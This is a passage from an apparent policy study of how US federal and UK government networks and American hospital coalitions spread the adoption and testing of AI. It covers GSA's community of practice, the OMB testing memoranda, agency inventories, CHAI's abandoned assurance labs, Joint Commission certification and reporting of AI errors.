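GSA launched its AI Community of Practice in late 2019, though it now gives 2020 as the founding year. Steven Babitch, who led the community, wrote in *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice* that its purpose was to "accelerate the thoughtful adoption of AI". Members would share best practices, lessons learned and success stories. At the first meeting, they discussed chatbots and the use of AI in grant making, and heard about a framework for deciding whether a problem was suitable for AI. Babitch also wanted the community to address gaps in privacy, security and ethical requirements, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA's AI Community of Practice Outlines Workforce Partnership Priorities*.

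A year later the community had 959 members. GSA warned them on the sign-up page, *Artificial Intelligence Community*, that anything they wrote to the mailing list could be released under the Freedom of Information Act, so they had the same reason as GovAI Coalition members to avoid criticizing a vendor in writing.

The community then grew mostly through training. According to GSA's *Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2023*, membership rose from 1,219 to 2,895 in one year. Of the 1,676 new members, 1,035 joined in September, when Stanford University taught a six-session online course for federal employees. Stanford designed the course partly to meet the requirements of the 2022 AI Training Act, so Congress was indirectly responsible for much of that year's growth.

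The course reached 4,842 people, more than the community's membership. But someone who joins a mailing list to attend a webinar may not have met anyone from another agency. In Brown and Duguid's terms, the membership is a large network of practice, perhaps with a few small communities of practice inside it. Such communities were most likely to form in the working groups. In 2023 there were three, on responsible AI, natural language processing and computer vision. They met regularly and published a toolkit for AI governance.

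GSA measured the year's success by the number of members, agencies and events, and by its newsletter's open rate (81 percent). Its report doesn't cover how many agencies used the toolkit or whether any agency tested a system differently because of it. Nearly all of the report's evidence is at the first of the four levels.

Vendors also took part in the program through two "Applied AI Challenges" in 2023. Companies and other outside groups submitted 141 proposals, and the finalists presented their products to agencies. One winning product predicted behavioral emergencies in hospitals, and another automated contract work with ChatGPT. GSA said the purpose was to connect promising technologies with the offices that run AI programs. The events drew 145 and 168 people from government, compared with an average of 2,266 at the Stanford sessions. Still, an agency that later bought one of these products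 would have heard about it from the seller, at an event that its own professional network had organized.

By early 2025, the community had more than 12,000 members from more than 100 federal, state and local agencies, according to GSA's *Community of Practice*. The 2024 training series again helped it grow. GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reported more than 14,000 registrations for 21 sessions. Ann Lewis, then head of the GSA division that ran the community, told FedScoop that thousands of government workers were teaching one another about uses of AI and best practices.

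### Sessions on adoption and on risk

Nine of the community's events and training sessions have subjects that are public and specific enough to classify.

| Main subject | Events and sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Uses of AI and ways to adopt it (7) | A State Department chatbot demonstration, the two vendor challenges and a Stanford session on public-sector uses, all in 2023; a 2024 session on how AI may benefit the government; a 2026 symposium on speeding up the adoption of generative AI; a 2026 hackathon for building AI agents |
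| The technology itself (2) | Stanford sessions in 2023 on foundation models and on robotics |
| Testing or risk (0) | None |

This count is lopsided but small. GSA held 27 government-wide events in fiscal year 2023 and 13 in fiscal year 2024. It keeps records of past events behind a member login, as it notes in *Events and training*. The monthly meetings, which include guest speakers and agency demonstrations, could cover any topic.

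The courses also dealt with risk more than their titles suggest. The 2023 course was due to cover examples of harm from AI and techniques that developers can use to reduce it, according to its schedule, *AI Training*. The 2024 series had separate tracks for buyers, leaders and technical staff. The buyers' track covered risk management and ethics, according to an earlier GSA post on the series, and the technical track included ways to evaluate and mitigate risks, according to GSA's *2024 AI Training Series for Government Employees Frequently Asked Questions*. At least two of the three tracks therefore dealt with risk, though the descriptions don't give the number of sessions.

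Every 2024 session lasted an hour, with no assignments in between, so participants had little chance to learn by doing the work. The autumn 2026 hackathon ran for three months and let participants build something themselves. A similar event in which members tried to break an agency's chatbot would give them hands-on practice in red-teaming.

GSA was emphasizing adoption before the second Trump administration, and used the word in the community's first statement of purpose. The working group on responsible AI, one of three in 2023, is missing from a later list of five "practice areas", which are generative AI, reinforcement learning, AI security, natural language processing and computer vision. The same page lists M-24-10, the Biden administration's main AI memorandum, as the basis for training, so the group had probably ended before the policy changed. Its members may have felt that responsibility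 belonged in every group, and AI security also deals with risk.

The community's stated goals have changed less than the policies. Its vision in 2023 was for "responsible deployment" of AI to become a normal part of government, and that was still its vision in November 2026. According to GSA's *About the community*, the mission now begins with promoting "responsible, trustworthy, and effective adoption" and then repeats most of the earlier wording about best practices and ethical deployment. The new goals include sharing "success stories" and offering sessions on ethics and regulatory compliance.

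GSA used to cite a Biden executive order and M-24-10 as the network's legal basis. It now cites M-25-21, the memorandum that replaced M-24-10, and an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In 2023, two of the steering committee's eight members came from universities. All seven current members work for federal agencies, including one at OMB.

### Why the community became "SI"

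On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. By mid-October, GSA had renamed its network the SI Community of Practice.

The executive order applies the term "super intelligence" to whatever federal law already defines as AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that routes help-desk tickets would count, although researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts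 unchanged. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The White House said it made the change because the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This is promotional language, and it now appears at the top of a network that is also supposed to teach caution. Most of the community's other wording stayed the same, and GSA still promises sessions on "AI ethics".

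The renaming is a small example of coercive pressure. An order from above changed the network's public language in under three weeks, without members having to persuade one another. But the change was uneven. Giella found both terms in use at several departments, and half of the 12 research projects in one Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names. Wording on a website is also about the easiest thing for staff to change and for a superior to check, whereas testing systems takes far more work and its results are harder to see.

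### What the budget office required

OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024 and replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. Both memoranda require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses and follow minimum practices for the most consequential ones.

| | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses that need precautions | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
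| Before use | Impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions, independent evaluation | Pre-deployment testing, impact assessment with an independent review |
| During use | Monitoring, staff training, human oversight, ways to appeal | Largely the same |
| Deadline for the practices | December 2024, with extensions possible | April 2026 |
| If an agency can't comply | Stop using the system or obtain a waiver | Stop using the system or obtain a waiver |

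The newer memorandum therefore kept more of the older one than its title, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, might suggest. But it dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce discrimination and to notify people a system had harmed. It also exempts some small, temporary pilots.

An impact assessment here is a written account of what a system is for, what benefit the agency expects, what could go wrong and whether the data are good enough. Pre-deployment testing checks whether the system works in conditions close to those of its real use, so it is similar to local evaluation. An agency can complete an impact assessment at a desk, but testing requires data, time and someone who can interpret the results.

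The biggest change may have been in which uses the rules cover. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the Biden administration asked for risk details on systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, while the Trump administration asked for them only where AI is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Suppose a system ranks tips about possible threats and a human agent reads the ranked list before deciding which to pursue. The ranking clearly influences which tips get attention, but an agency can argue that the agent's judgment is the principal basis for the decision.

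Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 federal inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses, including some in medical diagnosis, received the high-impact label for the first time.

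No network could have made these changes by persuasion in a single year, or prevented them. A community of practice can teach an agency how to test a system that ranks threats, but after such a reclassification the agency is no longer required to test it.

### What agencies reported

The inventories give a better view of AI in federal agencies than any comparable source gives for American cities. The community had planned to build its own collection of AI uses soon after its launch, but the inventories that researchers now rely on came from a 2020 executive order.

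In 2023, 21 US federal agencies reported uses of AI in their inventories. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69 percent more than a year earlier and five times as many as in 2023. Brookings thinks part of the increase came from clearer reporting instructions and part from real growth. The inventories are incomplete. Agencies write their own entries, some offices aren't sure what to include, and uses introduced by the Department of Government Efficiency are missing.

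Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the reported AI uses. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, midsize agencies 48, and small agencies 5. Many uses are routine office work, but 166 at the Department of Veterans Affairs support health and medical services, and 170 at the Justice Department support law enforcement.

US federal agencies labeled 445 of their AI uses in 2025 as high-impact. For each one, they were supposed to report on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that agencies left out some of the required information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use.

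This figure is bad, but an entry counts as incomplete if a single required item is missing, so it may describe a system that staff tested thoroughly. An agency can also fill in every box about a poor test, as vendors can with a FactSheet. The inventories describe 2025, and agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place. The inventories show that most agencies were not yet fully documenting their precautions in the year before the deadline, but not how many had complied when it passed or how many stopped using a system because it failed.

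GSA's plan for complying with M-25-21, *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), describes a committee that reviews every request to use AI. Before deploying a high-impact system, its owners must submit an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and results from real-world tests. Approved systems then need monitoring and yearly re-registration. GSA classifies the face-matching software on Login.gov, which people use to prove their identity to federal websites, as high-impact.

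The plan also connects the rules with the network. Zachary Whitman, who prepared it, sits on the community's steering committee. GSA expects the community to hold office hours and peer learning sessions, and to spread good practices across its divisions. GSA provides other agencies with a shared service, USAi, where they can run standard tests on several commercial models and compare the results. A small agency could use it to rule out an unsuitable model without building a test, but would still need to try the remaining models on its own cases.

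However, GSA's adoption of the plan is not evidence that it carries out the tests. The plan's most vivid example of peer learning is "Friday Demo Days," when employees show colleagues their AI projects. GSA says these are meant to "inspire peer adoption". The plan lists no similar regular event for showing colleagues a system that failed.

### The UK's transparency records

In November 2021 the British government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe an algorithmic tool, the data behind it, the people responsible for it, and its risks and how they have reduced them. Using the template was voluntary for more than two years, and few officials completed one in that time.

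In February 2024 the UK government announced that the standard would become a requirement for all departments. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with the public directly. This wording is closer to the Biden administration's test than to the test that replaced it, so departments would find it harder to leave out a system that ranks cases for a human to decide.

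The requirement had little visible effect at first. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the requirement began, and the public register then held fewer than ten records. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, acknowledged that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. Departments published more records in December, and the register held 33 by January 2025.

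| Stage | Published records |
| --- | --- |
| Voluntary, then nine months after the requirement was announced (November 2024) | Fewer than ten |
| After press criticism (January 2025) | 33 |

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, still considered this slow progress and warned in its March 2025 report, *Use of AI in Government*, that the delay was putting public trust at risk. The National Audit Office had surveyed 87 public bodies in late 2023 and found that 32 already used AI. Some of those uses would fall outside the standard, so the two figures don't give a compliance rate, but 33 records probably didn't cover everything departments were using by then.

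The committee was also worried about old computer systems, poor data and a shortage of digital skills. It found that the government had no systematic way to bring together what departments learned from AI pilots, even though British civil servants had a cross-government AI community. The government's *AI Playbook*, published a month before the report, had also made being open and collaborative one of its ten principles. Officials may still have learned a good deal from one another informally, but a parliamentary inquiry would have trouble detecting this.

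A transparency record also only describes a tool, and the standard doesn't require a department to run a particular test or to drop a tool that performs badly. Published records may help practitioners mainly by giving them something concrete to discuss. An official about to buy a similar tool can read another department's record, then call the team behind it to ask what the record leaves out.

### Orders, know-how and paperwork

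These two governments lend some support to the view that mandates change what organizations do and networks only help people comply. For more than two years, adoption of the British standard was voluntary and depended on officials persuading their peers, and almost none adopted it. Federal inventories cover 41 agencies because agencies have to submit them. Even the American community owes much of its growth to courses that helped to satisfy a law.

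A mandate without shared know-how may produce only paperwork. OMB can order an agency to test a system, but the agency's staff still need to know how to choose test cases and how many errors to tolerate. Brookings found that agencies lacked people with these skills. In 2024, the federal government posted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI capabilities. From the start of 2025 until its report in April 2026, Brookings counted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Staff cuts in early 2025 may also have removed many of the specialists hired the year before, because recent recruits were easier to dismiss. Contractors fill part of the gap. They helped develop 72 percent of the deployed systems for which agencies gave details, so agency staff often have to judge work they didn't do.

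Small agencies have the strongest case for a network. The 11 that reported in 2025 had 60 uses of AI among them, too few to justify an evaluator at each agency. If three agencies used similar software to sort correspondence, one could design a test on its own letters and help the other two repeat it on theirs.

But staff may also know how to complete an entry and leave it blank because doing so has no consequences. The British figures suggest that such consequences matter. The number of published records at least tripled in about two months after the press criticism, which is too short a time for departments to have acquired many new skills. Some records were probably already in preparation, but somebody still had to decide to finish and publish them.

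Which items American agencies leave blank in their inventories could help to separate the two explanations. Stating whether people can appeal a decision takes little expertise, but reporting a meaningful test takes much more. If agencies mostly complete the easy items and omit the test results, they probably need help with testing. If they skip both equally often, stricter enforcement would probably do more. Large agencies have more specialists and more members in the community, so a comparison would have to be among agencies of similar size.

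Pressure from above can get a department to publish a description of a tool within weeks, or to rename a network, but it is less likely to produce a good test, because a superior who can't judge the test will accept a poor one. Meyer and Rowan would expect agencies to meet a demand for testing for appearance's sake. A colleague from another agency who has tested a similar system is much better able to notice that the test cases were too easy.

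An order can in turn make it safer for officials to use what they learn from a network. Several federal technologists told Brookings that White House directives had given them cover to experiment with AI in a cautious bureaucracy. A testing requirement could also protect an official who wants to delay a popular project until the results are in. She could learn how to test from a colleague in the community and cite M-25-21 when her superiors asked why the launch was late.

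M-25-21 tells agencies to speed up their use of AI as well as to test the riskiest uses, and an agency can show progress on the first much more easily than on the second. This weakens the blunt view, which also depends on mandates favoring caution. The community's program is similarly weighted, with many demonstrations and some teaching about risk. Neither the American nor the British record includes a case in which an official learned a test from another agency, ran it because a rule required it, and then changed or stopped a deployment because of the result.

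## Hospital networks and the testing of clinical AI

Hospitals can test AI more easily than cities and government departments can, because they already record what happens to their patients. If a model predicts that someone will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, staff can check a few days later whether it was right. Some hospitals have also compared their failure rates with each other, as the intensive care units in Michigan did with infections. Networks should therefore find it easier to spread testing among hospitals than among most other deployers.

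Three American networks have tried to spread safety practices for clinical AI. The Health AI Partnership coaches clinics with little money or expertise as they put one AI tool into use. The Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN) is a group of large hospital systems that work with Microsoft. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) writes shared guidance and has about 3,000 members, including hospitals, technology companies and patient groups.

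### A sepsis model that passed its first tests

A Duke University model shows how much a hospital can miss if it tests only on old records. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) reports that Duke's developers used 17,491 hospital visits to train a model to predict sepsis in children, then tested it on 6,545 later visits. With the threshold set to catch a fifth of the sepsis cases, about 85 percent of the alarms on the later visits were correct.

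The developers then ran a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions about current patients but clinicians don't see the predictions. The developers had expected about two alarms a day. Over two months and 1,475 visits, the model raised about 30 a day, or more than one per visit. It flagged almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

The problem was label leakage, meaning the training data contained clues to the answer that a model wouldn't have in real use. The developers retrained the model without a processing step called layer normalization and tested it again on old records. Its area under the curve fell slightly, from 0.816 to 0.782, but its average precision fell from 0.483 to 0.01, which implies that nearly all alarms would have been false. The area under the curve alone would have looked reassuring, as with the sample scores in the GovAI Coalition's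 FactSheet.

Duke found the fault before any doctor relied on the model, and could retrain the model because its own staff had built it. A small clinic that buys a model can find and fix faults that early only if someone shows it how to run a silent trial and the vendor agrees to make the fixes.

### Coaching five sites

Duke also coordinates the Health AI Partnership, which the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation funds, according to the American Medical Association. The partnership's researchers interviewed nearly 90 people in healthcare and related fields and identified eight decisions in the life of an AI tool, from choosing a problem to updating or retiring the product. The fifth is to evaluate the tool's safety, effectiveness and fairness in its intended setting before anyone uses it on patients. The GovAI Coalition and the Conference of Mayors left testing out of their basic steps.

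More experienced hospitals contribute advice and mentors. Less experienced organizations could apply to a free "practice network" that ran from August 2024 to August 2025. The network accepted four federally funded community clinics and one community hospital, and each had to deploy one tool of its choice.

| Site | Tool |
| --- | --- |
| Clinic in Minneapolis | A model that predicts missed appointments, from the records vendor Epic |
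| Clinic in Flagstaff, Arizona | A scribe that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes |
| Clinic in Cleveland, Texas | A scribe |
| Clinic in San Diego | Screening for eye disease caused by diabetes |
| Hospital in Raleigh, North Carolina | Epic's sepsis model |

The sites received mentors, project plans and a shared library of templates. Specialists held office hours on contracts, regulation and product liability. Such coaching is well suited to teaching the know-how that Brown and Duguid thought documents convey poorly, because a mentor can look at a clinic's own test results and explain what is wrong with them. But the five sites had four kinds of tool, so they had less to learn from one another than the Michigan units, which were all trying to prevent the same infection. Only the two clinics with AI scribes could compare results directly.

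The sites could also learn about Epic's open-source program for evaluating models. Two of the five sites were deploying Epic's models, so Epic was supplying both the product and a way to check it. This is convenient, and anyone can inspect the program's code, but a clinic would still need independent advice on which results should stop a launch.

Balu and Hasan call the partnership's program the "AI Adoption Acceleration Program", a more enthusiastic name than its eight steps might suggest. The partnership also co-hosts monthly online sessions for clinics, including one about adopting an AI scribe, titled *The Little Clinic That Could*. Participants reported learning both caution and enthusiasm. One credited the partnership with helping to build a framework for evaluating AI, and another said that seeing other groups' priorities gave a sense of "where the high value applications are". The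 program's leaders chose these comments for a presentation, so the comments are weak evidence of the program's effects.

An independent evaluation may provide better evidence, but its findings were not yet available when *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* described the program in October 2025. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) recommend judging such programs by whether they spread safe and effective use, rather than by adoption rates, and they expect good coaching to end some investments in tools that don't work. By this standard, a site that tested an AI scribe and rejected it could be a success. The evaluators would need to report such cases separately, because they would appear as failures in a count of completed launches.

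Gulamali and colleagues also argue that governments should help hospitals and clinics build these skills before requiring them to test AI. If local validation became mandatory now, they reason, poorer clinics could not comply and would have to do without AI, while richer hospitals kept using it. They point to the federal centers that helped medical practices install electronic records. By 2014, 89 percent of participating practices had adopted at least some electronic records, compared with 58 percent of other practices. This comparison has a selection effect, since practices that sign up for help with electronic records probably want them already.

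The strength of their argument depends on the tool. A clinic with no eye specialist could harm diabetic patients by delaying a good screening system. But if a clinic can't tell whether its AI scribe invents symptoms, a rule that kept it from using the scribe would protect its patients. Governments could also combine teaching with pressure, as the organizers in Michigan did.

### TRAIN and the registry of results

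Sixteen hospital systems, including Cleveland Clinic, Johns Hopkins Medicine and Mass General Brigham, formed TRAIN with Microsoft in March 2024, the American Hospital Association (2024) reported. The members agreed to share advice on topics such as monitoring algorithms, and planned an online portal where hospitals could register the clinical AI they use. Members would also get tools to measure a model's results, including for different groups of patients, according to Microsoft's *New consortium of healthcare leaders announces formation of Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2024).

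The most ambitious plan was a federated national registry of outcomes, in which each hospital would keep its patient records and contribute only its results. Members don't share their data or algorithms with each other, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Healthcare leaders launch Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network*. Suppose ten hospitals use the same sepsis model and one has three times as many false alarms as the rest. No hospital could see this from its own figures, but a registry could reveal it and give that hospital a reason to look for the cause.

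These were goals at the launch, so they don't show that members have changed what they do. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) lists TRAIN among the existing forums where hospitals learn from each other, but its early example of an outcomes registry is from the American College of Radiology. Hospitals automatically send the college outcome data from certain AI tools, and the college reports back on how each organization is doing. This reporting is the closest counterpart in clinical AI to Michigan's quarterly infection rates, and a professional society runs it for a single specialty.

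### CHAI's plan for testing labs

CHAI is much larger than the other two and asks less of its members. They can join working groups, comment on drafts and use the resulting guides as they see fit. *Building Trust, Together* (2026), published by CHAI, reports that the coalition had more than 200 member health systems and about 1,000 people active in its working groups, supported by fewer than ten staff.

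The results that CHAI (2026) highlighted for its work in 2025 are almost all measures of participation. More than 650 members attended its meetings, and 15 to 80 or more experts joined each working group session. CHAI also reported more than 220 downloads of working group publications over about ten weeks in 2026, which is small for a coalition with thousands of members, even for such a short period. The highlighted results do not include the number of hospitals that had tested a model or changed a deployment because of CHAI's guidance.

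CHAI once had a much more demanding plan. In late 2023, its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs", independent organizations that would test AI products before hospitals bought them. Brian Anderson, a former family physician, helped found the coalition in 2021 and now leads it. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that he promoted about 30 labs across the country, so that they could test products on varied groups of patients. At least 32 companies had expressed interest, and Anderson told reporters that two labs would be running by the end of 2024.

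A lab could have prevented much repeated work. If 500 hospitals were considering the same bad product, all of them, including small hospitals with no data scientists, could have learned of its flaws from one good test. Hospitals would still have needed to evaluate products locally. Gulamali and colleagues cite studies in which a sepsis alert helped patients in one setting and made no difference in another, and Duke's model had seemed fine on Duke's own records until the silent trial.

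The plan had practical problems from the start. At a CHAI meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from member organizations were still discussing who the labs' customers would be, who would pay and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest. A lab inside a university hospital might have to test a product that competed with one the university had developed, and the vendor would have to trust the lab with its intellectual property.

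Anderson said that early in 2025 one of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He concluded that hospitals needed help monitoring the AI they already had more than they needed tests before purchase. CHAI dropped the labs and began recommending companies that sell monitoring and governance services. It didn't announce the change until June 2025. Anderson told one audience that month that the labs were "not dead", but he later called them a misstep.

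CHAI did announce one partnership that resembled an assurance lab. Under the May 2025 arrangement, the company BeeKeeper AI would run vendors' heart failure models on patient data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai's and Morehouse. This may explain why Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* reported that CHAI had established two assurance labs, while Fierce Healthcare concluded that the project had lapsed.

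Anderson had good reason to care about monitoring, since a model can get worse after a hospital installs it. But monitoring has to happen at every hospital, so the change gave up much of the saving that a shared test would have brought. A hospital that can't afford to monitor five models probably can't pay a company to monitor fifty either. Some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying membership fees. If CHAI recommends any of those startups to hospitals, it has a financial interest in its advice.

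### The attack by health officials

In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of health and human services, and Marty Makary, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), criticized CHAI in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that established technology companies and large hospital systems had built and funded the coalition, perhaps to undercut new competitors. In their view, the Biden administration had then let these incumbents act as regulators and hold back startups. They called this "regulatory outsourcing". On safety, they asked why the government would leave oversight to companies that profit from the products. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. warned on social media of a "regulatory cartel".

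Anderson replied in a letter to members that CHAI "has no regulatory mission or role", Becker's Hospital Review reported. He described its frameworks as voluntary advice that reflects a consensus among members and helps inform the people responsible for making AI safe and effective. He also presented CHAI's work as consistent with the administration's plans to speed up AI.

Anderson was right about CHAI's legal position. Two federal health officials had sat on its board, but without votes, and both had resigned by July 2024. Testing by the labs never became mandatory. O'Neill's concern about informal power is harder to dismiss. He told Politico that startups might feel pressure to join CHAI to compete. If most large hospitals refused to consider a product without a lab report, a startup would need one even if no law required it, and organizations close to the startup's competitors might have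 written the test.

However, a little-known startup could also gain from an independent test. In 2024, 80 percent of hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplied their electronic records. A hospital that cannot compare products has good reason to accept whatever its records vendor offers, and that vendor is usually an incumbent. A lab with published methods and no stake in the products could have given a small company evidence to show buyers. The officials' argument is therefore stronger against labs run by incumbents than against shared testing in general.

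CHAI had dropped its plan for labs months before the attack, but the attack led two founding members, Microsoft and Amazon, to leave the coalition. Anderson said that no healthcare providers left. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that the dispute pushed the coalition to pay more attention to its members' needs and less to its brand, but doubted that it would win back the trust of those who had left.

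### From guidance to certification

In June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) announced that it would work with CHAI to bring guidance on AI to more than 80 percent of American healthcare organizations and programs. The Joint Commission is a private organization that inspects and accredits hospitals. It has more influence over them than CHAI does because many depend on its approval.

The two published Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* that September. It has seven elements:

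- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool, and whether they will validate or adjust it on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. They also advise hospitals to check tools after launch, and to check those closest to decisions about care more often than those that help with paperwork. Many of the recommendations include qualifiers such as "when possible" and "as appropriate". A rural hospital with 20 beds can therefore use them, but a hospital could also do very little and still believe it was following them.

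Hospitals often find it easier to set up a review than to keep testing. Bryan Health has groups for clinical matters, technology, law, quality and data, and each has written its own 12-question assessment of proposed AI tools. When Joyce and colleagues described this system in March 2026, Bryan was still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after launch. They also found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI.

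CHAI released more detailed playbooks in June 2026, after consulting more than 100 healthcare organizations. Days later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI. It certifies organizations rather than individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). The standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training.

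Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large hospital system in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the system's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data staff had used to evaluate it and their risk assessment. The assessor then asked the tool's intended users whether and how they used it. An emergency nurse said that staff treat its output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count.

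This is a far better check than reading a completed form, because a hospital would have trouble faking evaluation data and a nurse's knowledge of how the tool works. It also resembles the visits that INPO's teams make to nuclear plants. None of the AI networks in American cities or the federal government inspects its members in a comparable way.

It is less clear that the certificate changes what hospitals do. Klein said that his organization had worked on AI governance for years and volunteered to be assessed, so it had probably done most of this before the certificate existed. He had an incentive to speak well of an award his employer had just won, and he didn't mention any tool that the organization changed or dropped because of the inspection. Hospitals with poor oversight can choose not to apply. The Joint Commission would have much more leverage if it made the same inspection part of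 ordinary accreditation, but the officials' complaint about private regulators would then apply more strongly.

### Blinded reports of AI errors

The Joint Commission and CHAI also ask hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to an independent organization, in "blinded" reports that don't identify the hospital or the patient. For example, a nurse might notice after a software update that a sepsis model has stopped flagging patients on dialysis. The hospital would record this in its own incident system, remove identifying details and send the report to a Patient Safety Organization, which collects such reports under federal protection. If three other hospitals had reported the same fault, the organization could warn everyone who used the model.

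The two organizations favor voluntary reports partly because they want to avoid new regulation, which they fear could hold back useful AI. They named CHAI's "upcoming" Health AI Registry as one example of a suitable channel. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review said this registry "aggregates blinded safety reports". But in February 2026 CHAI described it as a public registry of model cards (short descriptions of AI products) and a common form for vendors and hospitals. A trial version had opened to founding partners in late 2025. A hospital could use such a registry to choose a product, but would not learn from it that the product had failed elsewhere.

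There is little sign that many blinded reports have arrived through other channels. In August 2026, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI said that healthcare had no central system for tracking how often AI tools give wrong or misleading answers, or how often those answers reach patients. It expanded its own reporting network, which has collected reports of medical device problems since 1972, to explicitly include AI errors. ECRI's Patient Safety Organization already holds more than eight million reports of safety events, some of which may involve AI without being labeled as such.

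ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of whom manage quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31 percent had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and people who had seen errors may have been more likely to answer, so these figures are poor estimates of how common errors are, though they do suggest that there are errors to report. The large share who were unsure may matter more, because a hospital would expect these people to know.

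Joyce and colleagues explain why AI errors are easy to miss. Patients and their families often notice mistakes in care first, but they usually can't tell that a hospital is using AI. Clinicians may not know either, or may blame a colleague for a mistake that began with a model. A model that makes the same error every time can also look normal to people who have never seen it do anything else.

Duke has tried to solve this by adding an AI flag to its ordinary form for reporting safety events. When someone selects it, a clinician with AI expertise and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. They record the event's cause and severity and what they did about it, and Duke tracks the totals by tool and location. Other hospitals could copy this easily because staff don't have to learn a second reporting system. However, the flag depends on someone suspecting that AI was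 involved, and other hospitals learn nothing from it unless Duke shares its findings. Joyce and colleagues recommend that governments offer hospitals some protection from liability to make them more willing to share.

### How many hospitals test their models

The best national figures come from an annual hospital survey that the American Hospital Association conducts with federal funding. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals using predictive AI in their electronic records rose from 66 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024. Predictive AI here means models that classify patients or score their risk, such as the risk of returning to hospital.

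Hospitals that used such models also reported how many they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that had tested | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any model for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Any model for bias | 73% | 74% |

The share of hospitals that tested any of their models barely changed, while the share that tested most of them rose considerably. It seems that hospitals already doing some testing became more thorough, but that testing did not spread much to the rest.

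From 2023 to 2024, the share of hospitals with predictive models that had tested most or all of them locally for accuracy rose by 8 points. The share that had tested at least a few rose by 2 points, to 82 percent. Nong and colleagues, who used the same survey, reported 61 percent for 2023, but as Gulamali and colleagues make clear, that figure includes only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. Comparing it with the 82 percent for 2024 would overstate the increase as 21 points.

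By hospitals' own account, accuracy testing kept up with the growing use of predictive AI between 2023 and 2024. Multiplying the adoption and testing rates gives rough estimates for all hospitals. In 2023, about 42 percent used predictive AI and had tested most of it for accuracy, while 24 percent used it but had not tested most of it or did not know whether they had. In 2024, these shares were about 50 and 21 percent.

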